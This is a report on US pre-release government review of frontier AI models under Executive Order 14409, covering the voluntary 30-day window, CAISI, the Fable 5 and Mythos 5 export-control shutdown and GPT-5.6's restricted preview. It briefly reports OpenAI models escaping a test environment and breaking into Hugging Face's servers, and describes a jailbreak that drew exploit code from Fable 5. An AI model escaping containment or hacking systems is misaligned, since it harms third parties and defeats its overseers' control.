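# Government pre-release windows for frontier AI models and their effects on safety and competition

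## What a pre-release window is and how the United States came to have one

A pre-release window is a set period in which a government has access to a new artificial intelligence model before its developer gives it to other outside users. The United States has had one, at least on paper, since 2 June 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order requires federal agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models. The framework covers only frontier models with advanced hacking ability. Frontier models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

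Supporters claim two benefits for the window. First, officials can test what a model can do, above all whether it can break into computer systems, while few people have it. Second, defenders get a head start. A model that finds software flaws is as useful to a bank patching its systems as to a thief trying to rob it, so the bank gains if it gets the model first. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* describes an early draft with both aims, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) would run classified evaluations and security testers in sectors such as finance and healthcare would also get access. A fact sheet that accompanied the signed order, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts more emphasis on the head start, referring to "secure early access for trusted partners to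 strengthen cybersecurity". Trusted partners are organisations that may use a model after the government and before the general public.

These two aims have different requirements, so a window could easily serve one well and the other badly. Testing takes a small number of skilled people and, ideally, a version of the model that will not refuse dangerous requests. A head start does little good unless many hospitals, banks and utilities receive the model, and each new recipient is another place from which it could leak.

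### How a model reaches the public

Training a frontier model produces a large set of numbers, the model weights, which determine how the model responds to what users type. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Normally the developer's own staff use it first, for their work and to look for faults. Selected customers get access next, and then the public, through an app or a paid connection to the developer's computers. This practice of giving a model to successively larger groups is called staged release. The developer keeps the weights throughout and can add filters, close an account or withdraw the model.

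A developer loses all of that control when it publishes a model's weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and alter it, and the developer cannot recall it. Testing can therefore affect who gets such a model only if it happens before release. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, advised the government to set criteria for which dual-use models (those with both civilian and military or harmful uses) should be tested before their developers make the weights widely available.

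A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model before outside users get it. Developers run these evaluations themselves, and some also let government bodies run them. A pre-release window is the time a government has to run its evaluations. American officials were running pre-deployment evaluations well before any executive order offered them a fixed number of days.

### Voluntary agreements, de facto mandates and statutory requirements

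Developers may give the government a model under very different kinds of pressure, and people who confuse these pressures quickly make mistakes when arguing about the window.

In a voluntary agreement, the developer agrees to give access and breaks no law if it later stops. The government's first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary. They were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

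A statutory requirement comes from an act of a legislature, either directly or through powers the act gives to officials, and a developer that ignores it risks legal penalties. Trump's order created no such requirement for developers, but bills in Congress would. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require pre-deployment evaluation of certain models.

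A de facto mandate lies between them. No law makes the request binding, but developers comply because they might otherwise lose government business or provoke a harsher rule. A possible example comes from the weeks before the order, when, according to Axios's *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), leading companies were cooperating with the White House and saw a need to work with it "to avoid more draconian steps". De facto mandates are hard to prove because a company that complies out of fear looks the same from outside as one that would have volunteered anyway.

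### The American and British evaluators

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates frontier models for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the Trump administration also shifted the center's focus towards the potential of commercial AI, while keeping its work on safety and vulnerabilities. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who take part in evaluations and comment on them.

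CAISI is a fragile institution. In May it had no permanent legal standing, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). By then Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, had lost the director's job after four days because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte in late June that would write CAISI into law. But by November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the "tiny" division still lacked a permanent leader,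 had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does the equivalent job for the British government. Britain founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It has also tested models before release with developers' cooperation, and it has worked closely with its American counterpart. When the American institute signed its first agreements with developers, it planned to work with UK AISI to give them feedback on safety. This collaboration later became a small complication for the drafters of Trump's order, because a period of exclusive American access might shut the British out.

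### From reporting duties to testing agreements

Washington's first serious attempt to look at frontier models was a demand for information. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, whose text is in the Federal Register (2023). It invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, and instructed the Commerce Secretary to make developers of powerful dual-use models report to the government on an ongoing basis. They had to disclose:

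- their training activities and plans, and how they protected the training process from attack;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model.

Until Commerce set its own technical criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The red-team results were to cover, among other things, whether a model could find software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them, so the government had already identified in 2023 the danger that led to the 2026 order.

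These duties were binding because they drew on a statute. Companies had to report the results of their own tests, but they didn't have to submit models for the government to test or wait between reporting and release. Axios corrected its 2026 story, *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, on this point. Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

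Government testing came about separately. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI under which it would receive major new models before and after their public release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes joint research on evaluating capabilities and risks and on reducing those risks. The agreements outlasted Biden's order, and the Trump administration renegotiated them to suit its priorities. But as the Congressional Research Service points out, they left out some frontier developers and did not let the public see the tests or their results.

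### Mythos and the agreements of May 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems and applications on its own. The company kept it from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations so that they could find and patch flaws in their software. When Anthropic proposed adding 70 more, the White House objected. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government. No statute required Anthropic to ask permission, and when the article was published it was unclear whether the company would contest the government's authority to limit distribution.

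Relations between the administration and Anthropic were already bad. In March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk, in effect blacklisting it, after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. By early May the administration was looking for ways around its own ban so agencies could use Mythos.

Most reporting treats Mythos as the trigger for the executive order, which seems right about the timing, but it was probably not the whole cause. Axios reported on a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local governments, and one of its sources said the work had begun before Mythos appeared. Anthropic's restraint also did not bind other developers. Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's capabilities by early May, and Chinese developers were trying to catch up.

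On 5 May CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models the public had never seen. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators could see what the underlying model could do. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings. SecureWorld concluded that every major American frontier developer was now taking part, although Meta was not among the five companies it named.

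A former federal official who had seen a draft of the executive order gave CyberScoop one reason for issuing it when so much testing was already under way. The official said that earlier evaluations had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, who explained what they expected their models to do, and that agencies now felt ready to examine models by themselves. The order would also give defenders outside government early access, which was not in CAISI's announcement.

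### The drafts and the abandoned signing

In early May, the options under discussion ranged from giving the government first access to models, with no power to block a release, to a process close to drug approval. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that future models should reach the public only after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

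The draft that leaked later that month was far milder. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces it in full. Developers could choose to give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before they released it to "other trusted partners", and a separate clause barred anyone from interpreting the section as authorising a mandatory licence or preclearance. Many news reports described the 90 days as the period before public release, which understates the possible delay because trusted partners would get the model before the public did. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*, citing The Information and other media, reported that the companies had pushed for 14 days instead.

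Trump was to sign on 21 May, and the White House had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," and added that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

The best-documented objector is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser in the White House and still had influence with him. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that he called the president that morning without other officials' knowledge. He reportedly warned that voluntary review would turn into a "de facto licensing regime", slow American developers and give China the lead. Sacks accepted that models like Mythos called for better defences, but he had argued on his podcast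 earlier that month that government approval solved "a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already keeping such models from the public. That reasonably describes what Anthropic had done, but as a policy it depends on every developer with a comparable model making the same choice.

Who else objected is less certain. Semafor named Sacks, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and said their case appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and staff in the vice president's office. Axios, in *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), also reported that Musk and Zuckerberg spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk denied this and said the president spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta gave the same account of Zuckerberg's call. Politico instead reported that Trump did not sign because too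 few chief executives could get to Washington for the photograph.

The order also raised practical doubts. An industry source asked Axios why the Treasury should have a leading role in finding software vulnerabilities, which is usually the job of NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The source also asked whether a company in the middle of its 90 days could still share the model with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favoured the order, conceded that developers that took part would release models later than those that did not, and that a role in choosing trusted partners would let officials favour some companies over others. They also wondered whether CAISI could keep up with releases; one critic had pointed to a recent three-month span in which developers released six models. They still thought the order was worth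 these drawbacks, because without one the government would keep getting access through informal channels, on terms that changed from case to case.

Industry was divided over the draft. OpenAI supported it, according to Semafor, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted it signed. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the pro-Trump right thought it was, if anything, too weak, and had urged the president to make testing mandatory.

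Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the order within days. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, Trump decided that a 30-day window had enough support from industry after a high-level meeting on Monday 1 June, which Sacks joined by telephone. He signed the order the next day. Axios, in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), credited Sacks with winning the shorter period and keeping the framework voluntary while others pressed for a mandatory one. It also reported that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the language against licensing, and it described the abandoned version as stricter. The leaked text of that version is stricter only in the length of the window. It already contains the clause against licensing, word for word, and the other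 differences in the section on frontier models are minor changes of wording.

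## How the thirty-day window works, from designation to release

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build a classified way of measuring how well models can hack and to design the voluntary framework. The window's working rules are in that framework, which the White House finished on time but declined to publish. The order is still the best guide to the sequence because anyone can read it in the Federal Register.

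### The steps in the order

The process begins with a benchmark, a set of tasks on which testers score every model in the same way. The White House order requires a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" but gives no example of a task or a passing score. Officials then choose a threshold, and any model that crosses it is a covered frontier model. *New AI Executive Order*, a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block, suggests that this could be a move away from thresholds based on computing power.

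Under Biden's order, a company could check its own computing records to see whether it had to report, but under Trump's it wouldn't know the threshold until officials told it. Officials have to share their assessments only "as appropriate". There are decent reasons to keep the test tasks secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model to do well or badly on them, and they might reveal which software flaws the NSA knows about. But the secrecy also means outsiders can't check whether the threshold is set at a sensible level.

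The NSA director makes the determination, which most accounts take to mean that the director rules on each model. That is probably how it works in practice, but the "determination" seems to refer to the choice of threshold. Under the clause on individual models, developers only "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether theirs qualify. Read literally, the text does not specify which official decides whether a particular model meets the threshold.

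A developer can approach the government while a model is still under development. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The text sets no minimum, so a developer could offer three days.

The 30 days in the signed order are the period before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", such as banks and hospitals. Summaries often treat them as the wait before public release, repeating a mistake from coverage of the 90-day draft. Mondaq and the Congressional Research Service both describe the period correctly, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, shortens it to "up to 30 days before release", which most readers will take to mean public release. The order caps the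 government's head start over the partners but sets no limit on the length of the partner stage or on how long the public waits.

The release of GPT-5.6 gives a rough idea of how long partners might have a model to themselves. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, news that the administration had cleared a broad launch came twelve days later, on 8 July. This happened before the framework existed, so it is weak evidence about later models.

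It is also unclear whether a private evaluator or UK AISI could test the model during the government's 30 days. The order puts the government ahead of the other trusted partners. Protect Democracy, a non-profit suing for the framework's text, describes the government's access as "exclusive" in its *Complaint* (2026), but that word does not appear in section 3.

The developer and the government choose the partners together, but the order sets no criteria for the choice and no way to resolve disagreements. Section 2 gives some idea of whom the drafters had in mind. It directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

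Section 3 ends with the clause against mandatory licensing or preclearance, unchanged from the leaked draft. The president gave up very little by including it because, as Just Security points out, he could lawfully have created such a requirement only under an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress. The clause also covers only section 3. Section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies hold under other laws and provides that the order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer could not rely on the order in court. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export-control powers against two Anthropic models, which affects how voluntary the window looks to everyone else.

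### Which agencies decide

The order gives agencies different parts in designing the system and in making the NSA director's determination.

| Body | Designing the benchmark and framework | Determining what is covered |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Leads | No named role |
| NSA, for the Secretary of War (the Secretary of Defense) | Leads | Decides |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for Homeland Security | Leads | Consulted |
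| National Cyber Director | Consulted | Consulted |
| President's science and technology adviser | Consulted | Consulted |
| Commerce, through NIST | Consulted | No named role |
| CAISI | Not named | Not named |

CAISI has the most experience testing frontier models before release, but the order assigns it no job. Its parent, NIST, has only a right to be consulted on the design. CAISI could still easily end up doing much of the testing, because the order does not cancel its agreements with developers, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. But the order gives CAISI no say over which models count as covered.

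The National Cyber Director's office seems to have expanded furthest beyond its formal role, which under the order is only to be consulted. Government records from the summer, listed in response to Protect Democracy's lawsuit, include 28 messages to AI companies identifying partners cleared for early access to a covered model. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government described those partners as coming from confidential customer lists sent to the cyber director's office. This suggests that in the "joint" choice of partners, the developer proposes its customers and officials clear them. The records may understate the NSA's part because the lawsuit did not name it as a defendant.

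The earliest of these messages dates from 25 June, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before the framework for doing so was ready. The message might concern GPT-5.6, which went to partners the next day, or Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was then returning to a limited set of government-approved users.

### The framework nobody outside can read

A White House official announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. The official said its unclassified status did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day the White House presented the framework to staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also lists Microsoft. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document.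 A month later, the companies were essentially working from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

Reports conflict on whether the companies had seen the framework earlier. Semafor's sources said on the morning of the meeting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen details. But Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and Axios later reported that industry had sent a draft back with proposed changes. It seems more likely than not that companies had seen a draft, and Semafor's sources may have meant the final version.

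The best account of the framework's contents is Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, which relies on several people briefed on the meetings. They said a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define state-of-the-art capabilities or national security risks. One source told Axios in September that the government was basically relying on companies to recognize when they were making a new frontier model.

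The order's definition is different. It covers only hacking ability, measured against a threshold, while "national security risks" could also include help with biological weapons. "State-of-the-art" also makes the test relative rather than absolute. If the best models improve quickly over the next year, a new model that matched today's best at hacking would be just as dangerous as that model is now, but it might no longer be state-of-the-art and could fall outside the framework. Officials may apply the classified threshold as well, but the public accounts do not explain how the two tests would work together.

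The access terms are more concrete. Companies should submit models as close as possible to the version they intend to release. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and officials from various agencies take part. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models", but did not specify whose employees. Nolan reads this as a restriction on the developer's own staff, which would be a significant demand, since they are normally a model's first users. Requiring near-final models lets testers examine something close to the real product, but at the point when the developer has the least time to change it.

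The framework exempts open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Axios' sources added that the framework expressly disclaims any restriction on open models "once they've been released". The order itself does not distinguish between open and closed models. The exemption may not last, because officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026).

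The case for the exemption is that the most capable models are closed, and that a voluntary American scheme cannot bind the Chinese companies behind many of the best open ones. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those models. That is fair for Chinese models, but it does not explain why an American developer about to publish a model's weights should be exempt, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The exemption also looks easy to exploit. Before release, only the developer has a model's weights, so whether the model counts as "closed-source" must depend on the developer's plans. A developer might escape review by saying it intended to publish the weights, then change its mind. Companies that work with open weights also told Nolan they were unsure whether they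 could submit models even if they wanted to, and this uncertainty affects competition too.

Other gaps concern access to models and incident reporting. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear which organisations would be trusted partners and whether foreign governments could qualify. In July, OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The final framework nonetheless has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that models cause before release.

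By early November the government had not published the text, and it had not leaked in full. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed coverage and foreign access among the unknowns. Protect Democracy requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the group.

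The refusal did reveal that the rules are short. According to Bot Mutiny, the government's index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. That length fits with reports of undefined terms. The government identified a draft executive order as its record of the framework's legal authority, but withheld that as well. The draft is from 24 May, three days after Trump abandoned the first signing.

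The government withheld the framework partly under Exemption 1, which protects classified national security information. But the official who discussed it in August had spoken of it as unclassified. The government may have classified all or part of it later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding it.

### A worked timeline

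Suppose an American developer finishes training a closed model called Heron at the start of 2027 and wants to follow the order exactly. The dates are invented, and the unpublished framework may fill some of the gaps.

- **4 January.** The developer asks whether Heron is covered. *No rule:* the order names no office to receive the question and sets no deadline for the answer. In September, Axios' sources still counted how to engage the government among the unanswered questions.

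- **15 January.** The NSA replies that Heron is covered. The developer disagrees, because in its own tests Heron hacks no better than models already on sale. *No rule:* the order provides no appeal and does not oblige officials to explain a score. The developer cannot rerun a classified benchmark, so it can argue or it can walk away from the framework.

- **25 January.** The developer gives in and the government gets access. Both sides count the 30 days from this date and plan to give Heron to partners on 24 February. *No rule:* the order does not fix the event that starts the count.

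- **10 February.** Engineers find a fault and retrain part of the model. *No rule:* the changed model might inherit the old one's test results, or it might need a fresh 30 days. If the framework does limit the developer's own staff during the review, the repair itself could be awkward.

- **24 February.** The 30 days are over, but the testers have not finished and ask for two more weeks. *No rule:* the order has no default on expiry, meaning a rule for what happens if the evaluator has not finished when the window ends. The wording favours release, since the access lasts "up to" 30 days and section 3 gives officials no power to extend it. But the developer still needs the government's cooperation in choosing partners, so it agrees to wait.

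- **10 March.** The results arrive, and they are bad: Heron can break into a widely used operating system without help. *No rule:* the order attaches no consequence to any result. It does not require the developer to fix anything or officials to warn the maker of the operating system. The developer adds some safeguards and gives Heron to 60 partners. Officials had objected to two others, and the order does not establish whose view should prevail.

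- **22 March.** Heron reaches the public, if the partner stage lasts twelve days as it did for GPT-5.6. *No rule:* the order does not determine when this stage ends or who ends it.

Heron reached the public 77 days after its developer first asked about it, and the order's only time limit applied to 30 of those days. A less cautious developer could have released it much sooner by refusing the extension or by never asking at all.

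In May the developer has an improved version, Heron 1.1, and the order has no rule for updates either. If every update needs its own review, a company that ships one every few weeks will nearly always have a model in the window. If the first review covers all updates, a developer could submit a version without dangerous abilities and add them later.

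## Why developers treat a voluntary window as compulsory

Heron's developer could have released its model without asking anyone, and the order contains no penalty for doing so. Yet leading developers mostly do what the government asks. The most likely explanation is that officials have other powers, and a developer that refuses a request has to guess whether they will use them.

Suppose waiting for the government costs a developer *c*, and having to withdraw a model costs it *L*. Let *p* be the probability of a forced withdrawal if the developer refuses a request, and *q* the probability if it cooperates. Cooperation is cheaper whenever *c* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*. With invented figures of $50 million for the delay and $1 billion for the withdrawal, cooperation is cheaper if refusal raises the risk of withdrawal by more than five percentage points. This can be true even when officials intend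 no threat and the developer thinks punishment is unlikely.

Before June 2026 a forced withdrawal was hypothetical. Then the Commerce Department caused one.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for cyber defenders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), in the weeks before launch the company had worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers to try to break Fable's safeguards.

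At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a Commerce licence, and he threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, because giving a foreign national access to controlled technology there can count as a "deemed export" under export law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

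The directive restricted only foreigners' access to both models. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. A developer that had already verified its users' nationality might have kept its American customers, though it would still have lost its foreign customers and the help of its foreign staff.

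Lutnick's letter did not explain the national security concern in any detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models for its own customers. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to prompt a model past its safeguards. When they used it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

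When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the shutdown did very little to stop attackers, who could have got the same help elsewhere.

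The jailbreak also doesn't explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was never on public sale. A worry about who had the model fits better. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. If that was the officials' worry, export controls were a more natural choice than they first seem.

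The government may also have asked Anthropic to take Fable down voluntarily before the ban. According to *Fable 6 the return of the king*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, the government made this request on 12 June, Anthropic replied that the concern was misplaced, and the export controls followed the same day. This exchange is less certain than the rest because Anthropic's published account does not mention it. If it happened, it is the clearest case so far of a company refusing a request and being penalised within hours.

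Anthropic's cooperation before the launch had not protected it either. A developer can let officials test its safeguards for weeks and still lose the model three days after release, so *q*, as used above, is not zero. This slightly weakens the case for cooperating, but most developers probably concluded that they should stay on good terms with the people who can send such letters.

### The security experts' letter

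On 14 June a group of security specialists asked Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the directive. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for the AI security start-up Corridor, organised the appeal. Nearly 150 people had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* accepted that AI had made it much easier to find and exploit software flaws. Its complaint was about this model and this jailbreak. According to SC Media, it called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at this work, and said the jailbreak had unlocked only secure code review, which it did not consider an offensive ability. It also asked the government to commit to an open, scientific process for assessing AI risks.

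Stamos gave a fuller version in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*. He said Mythos stands out because it can work through an enormous body of code for hours, find many flaws and then write complete working attacks. Amazon had bypassed a filter on Fable that, according to Stamos, GPT-5.5 did not have, but it had not claimed to get Fable to do what Mythos can.

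He offered two readings of the government's motives. The charitable one is that officials cared about cybersecurity and overreacted to something they did not fully understand. The other is that they wanted an excuse to punish a company they disliked, which was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon. The public evidence doesn't settle which is right, although the restrictions on OpenAI two weeks later make pure spite against Anthropic look less likely. The motive hardly matters to a rival developer, which could be next if officials overreact to weak evidence and has good reason not to annoy them if they punish companies that do.

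### What Anthropic gave to get the models back

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to more than 100 American institutions named in an annex, including their foreign employees. The letter did not mention Fable 5. Commerce had assessed "diversion risks", the danger that a model reaches someone who should not have it, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

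Anthropic made several promises and one technical change, a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests, also blocked more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding and debugging, and Fable 5 passed these to an older model. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought more highly of the original safeguards than the officials who ordered the ban did.

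The promises are more relevant to the window. For models that significantly advance abilities related to national security, Anthropic undertook to:

- give government partners earlier and wider access to both the models and their safeguards before broad release;
- assign technical staff to work beside the government's testers;
- report significant jailbreaks quickly and share the fixes for independent testing;
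- set aside computing power for government testing and research.

Much of this resembles what the executive order asks developers to do voluntarily. But Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that Anthropic had "committed" to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Baran (2026) reported that when Commerce withdrew the controls, it reserved the right to impose licensing again if the company failed to meet its obligations or circumstances changed. The promises may not be enforceable as a contract, but breaking them could bring licensing back, so "voluntary" no longer describes Anthropic's position very well.

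No other developer is known to have received such a letter at the time. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats Anthropic as a public example of what the American government can do. One example may be enough to make developers treat a voluntary window as compulsory, since they could all see what the shutdown involved.

### GPT-5.6 and the limited preview

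OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the same day that Lutnick partly restored Mythos. It had shown the model to the government over the previous month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect government approval of each customer or a limit of about 20 companies at launch.

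The national security concerns about GPT-5.6 came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to a report by The Information cited in TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model.

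OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. It did not want this kind of government access to become the norm, because such access kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. It complied because it thought this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

OpenAI also gave its own safety reason for the limited preview, which makes it harder to treat the preview as something the government simply imposed. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. The model therefore stayed below the "Critical" level for cyber ability in OpenAI's safety policy. Still, benchmarks can't capture every use of a model, and OpenAI cited that uncertainty as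 a reason to release it in phases. But Altman called the limited preview "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress.

Accounts of the partner list differ slightly too. OpenAI said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, while Axios and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that the government had approved the partners. "Approved" seems more accurate, given what Altman reportedly told his staff about case-by-case decisions.

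CAISI then did more testing, for which OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington. Axios reported on 8 July that, according to a source, the administration had since given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official rejected the term, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) dates the public launch to 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

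### Who chooses the early users

A week later, citing two people familiar with the matter, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the White House was extending this control to future models. Anthropic had previously chosen its own early users through Glasswing, and OpenAI had done the same through its equivalent programme, Daybreak. One source said the companies would now need explicit government approval for each partner. That week the administration had also launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws with private companies. A source said it would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could have new models.

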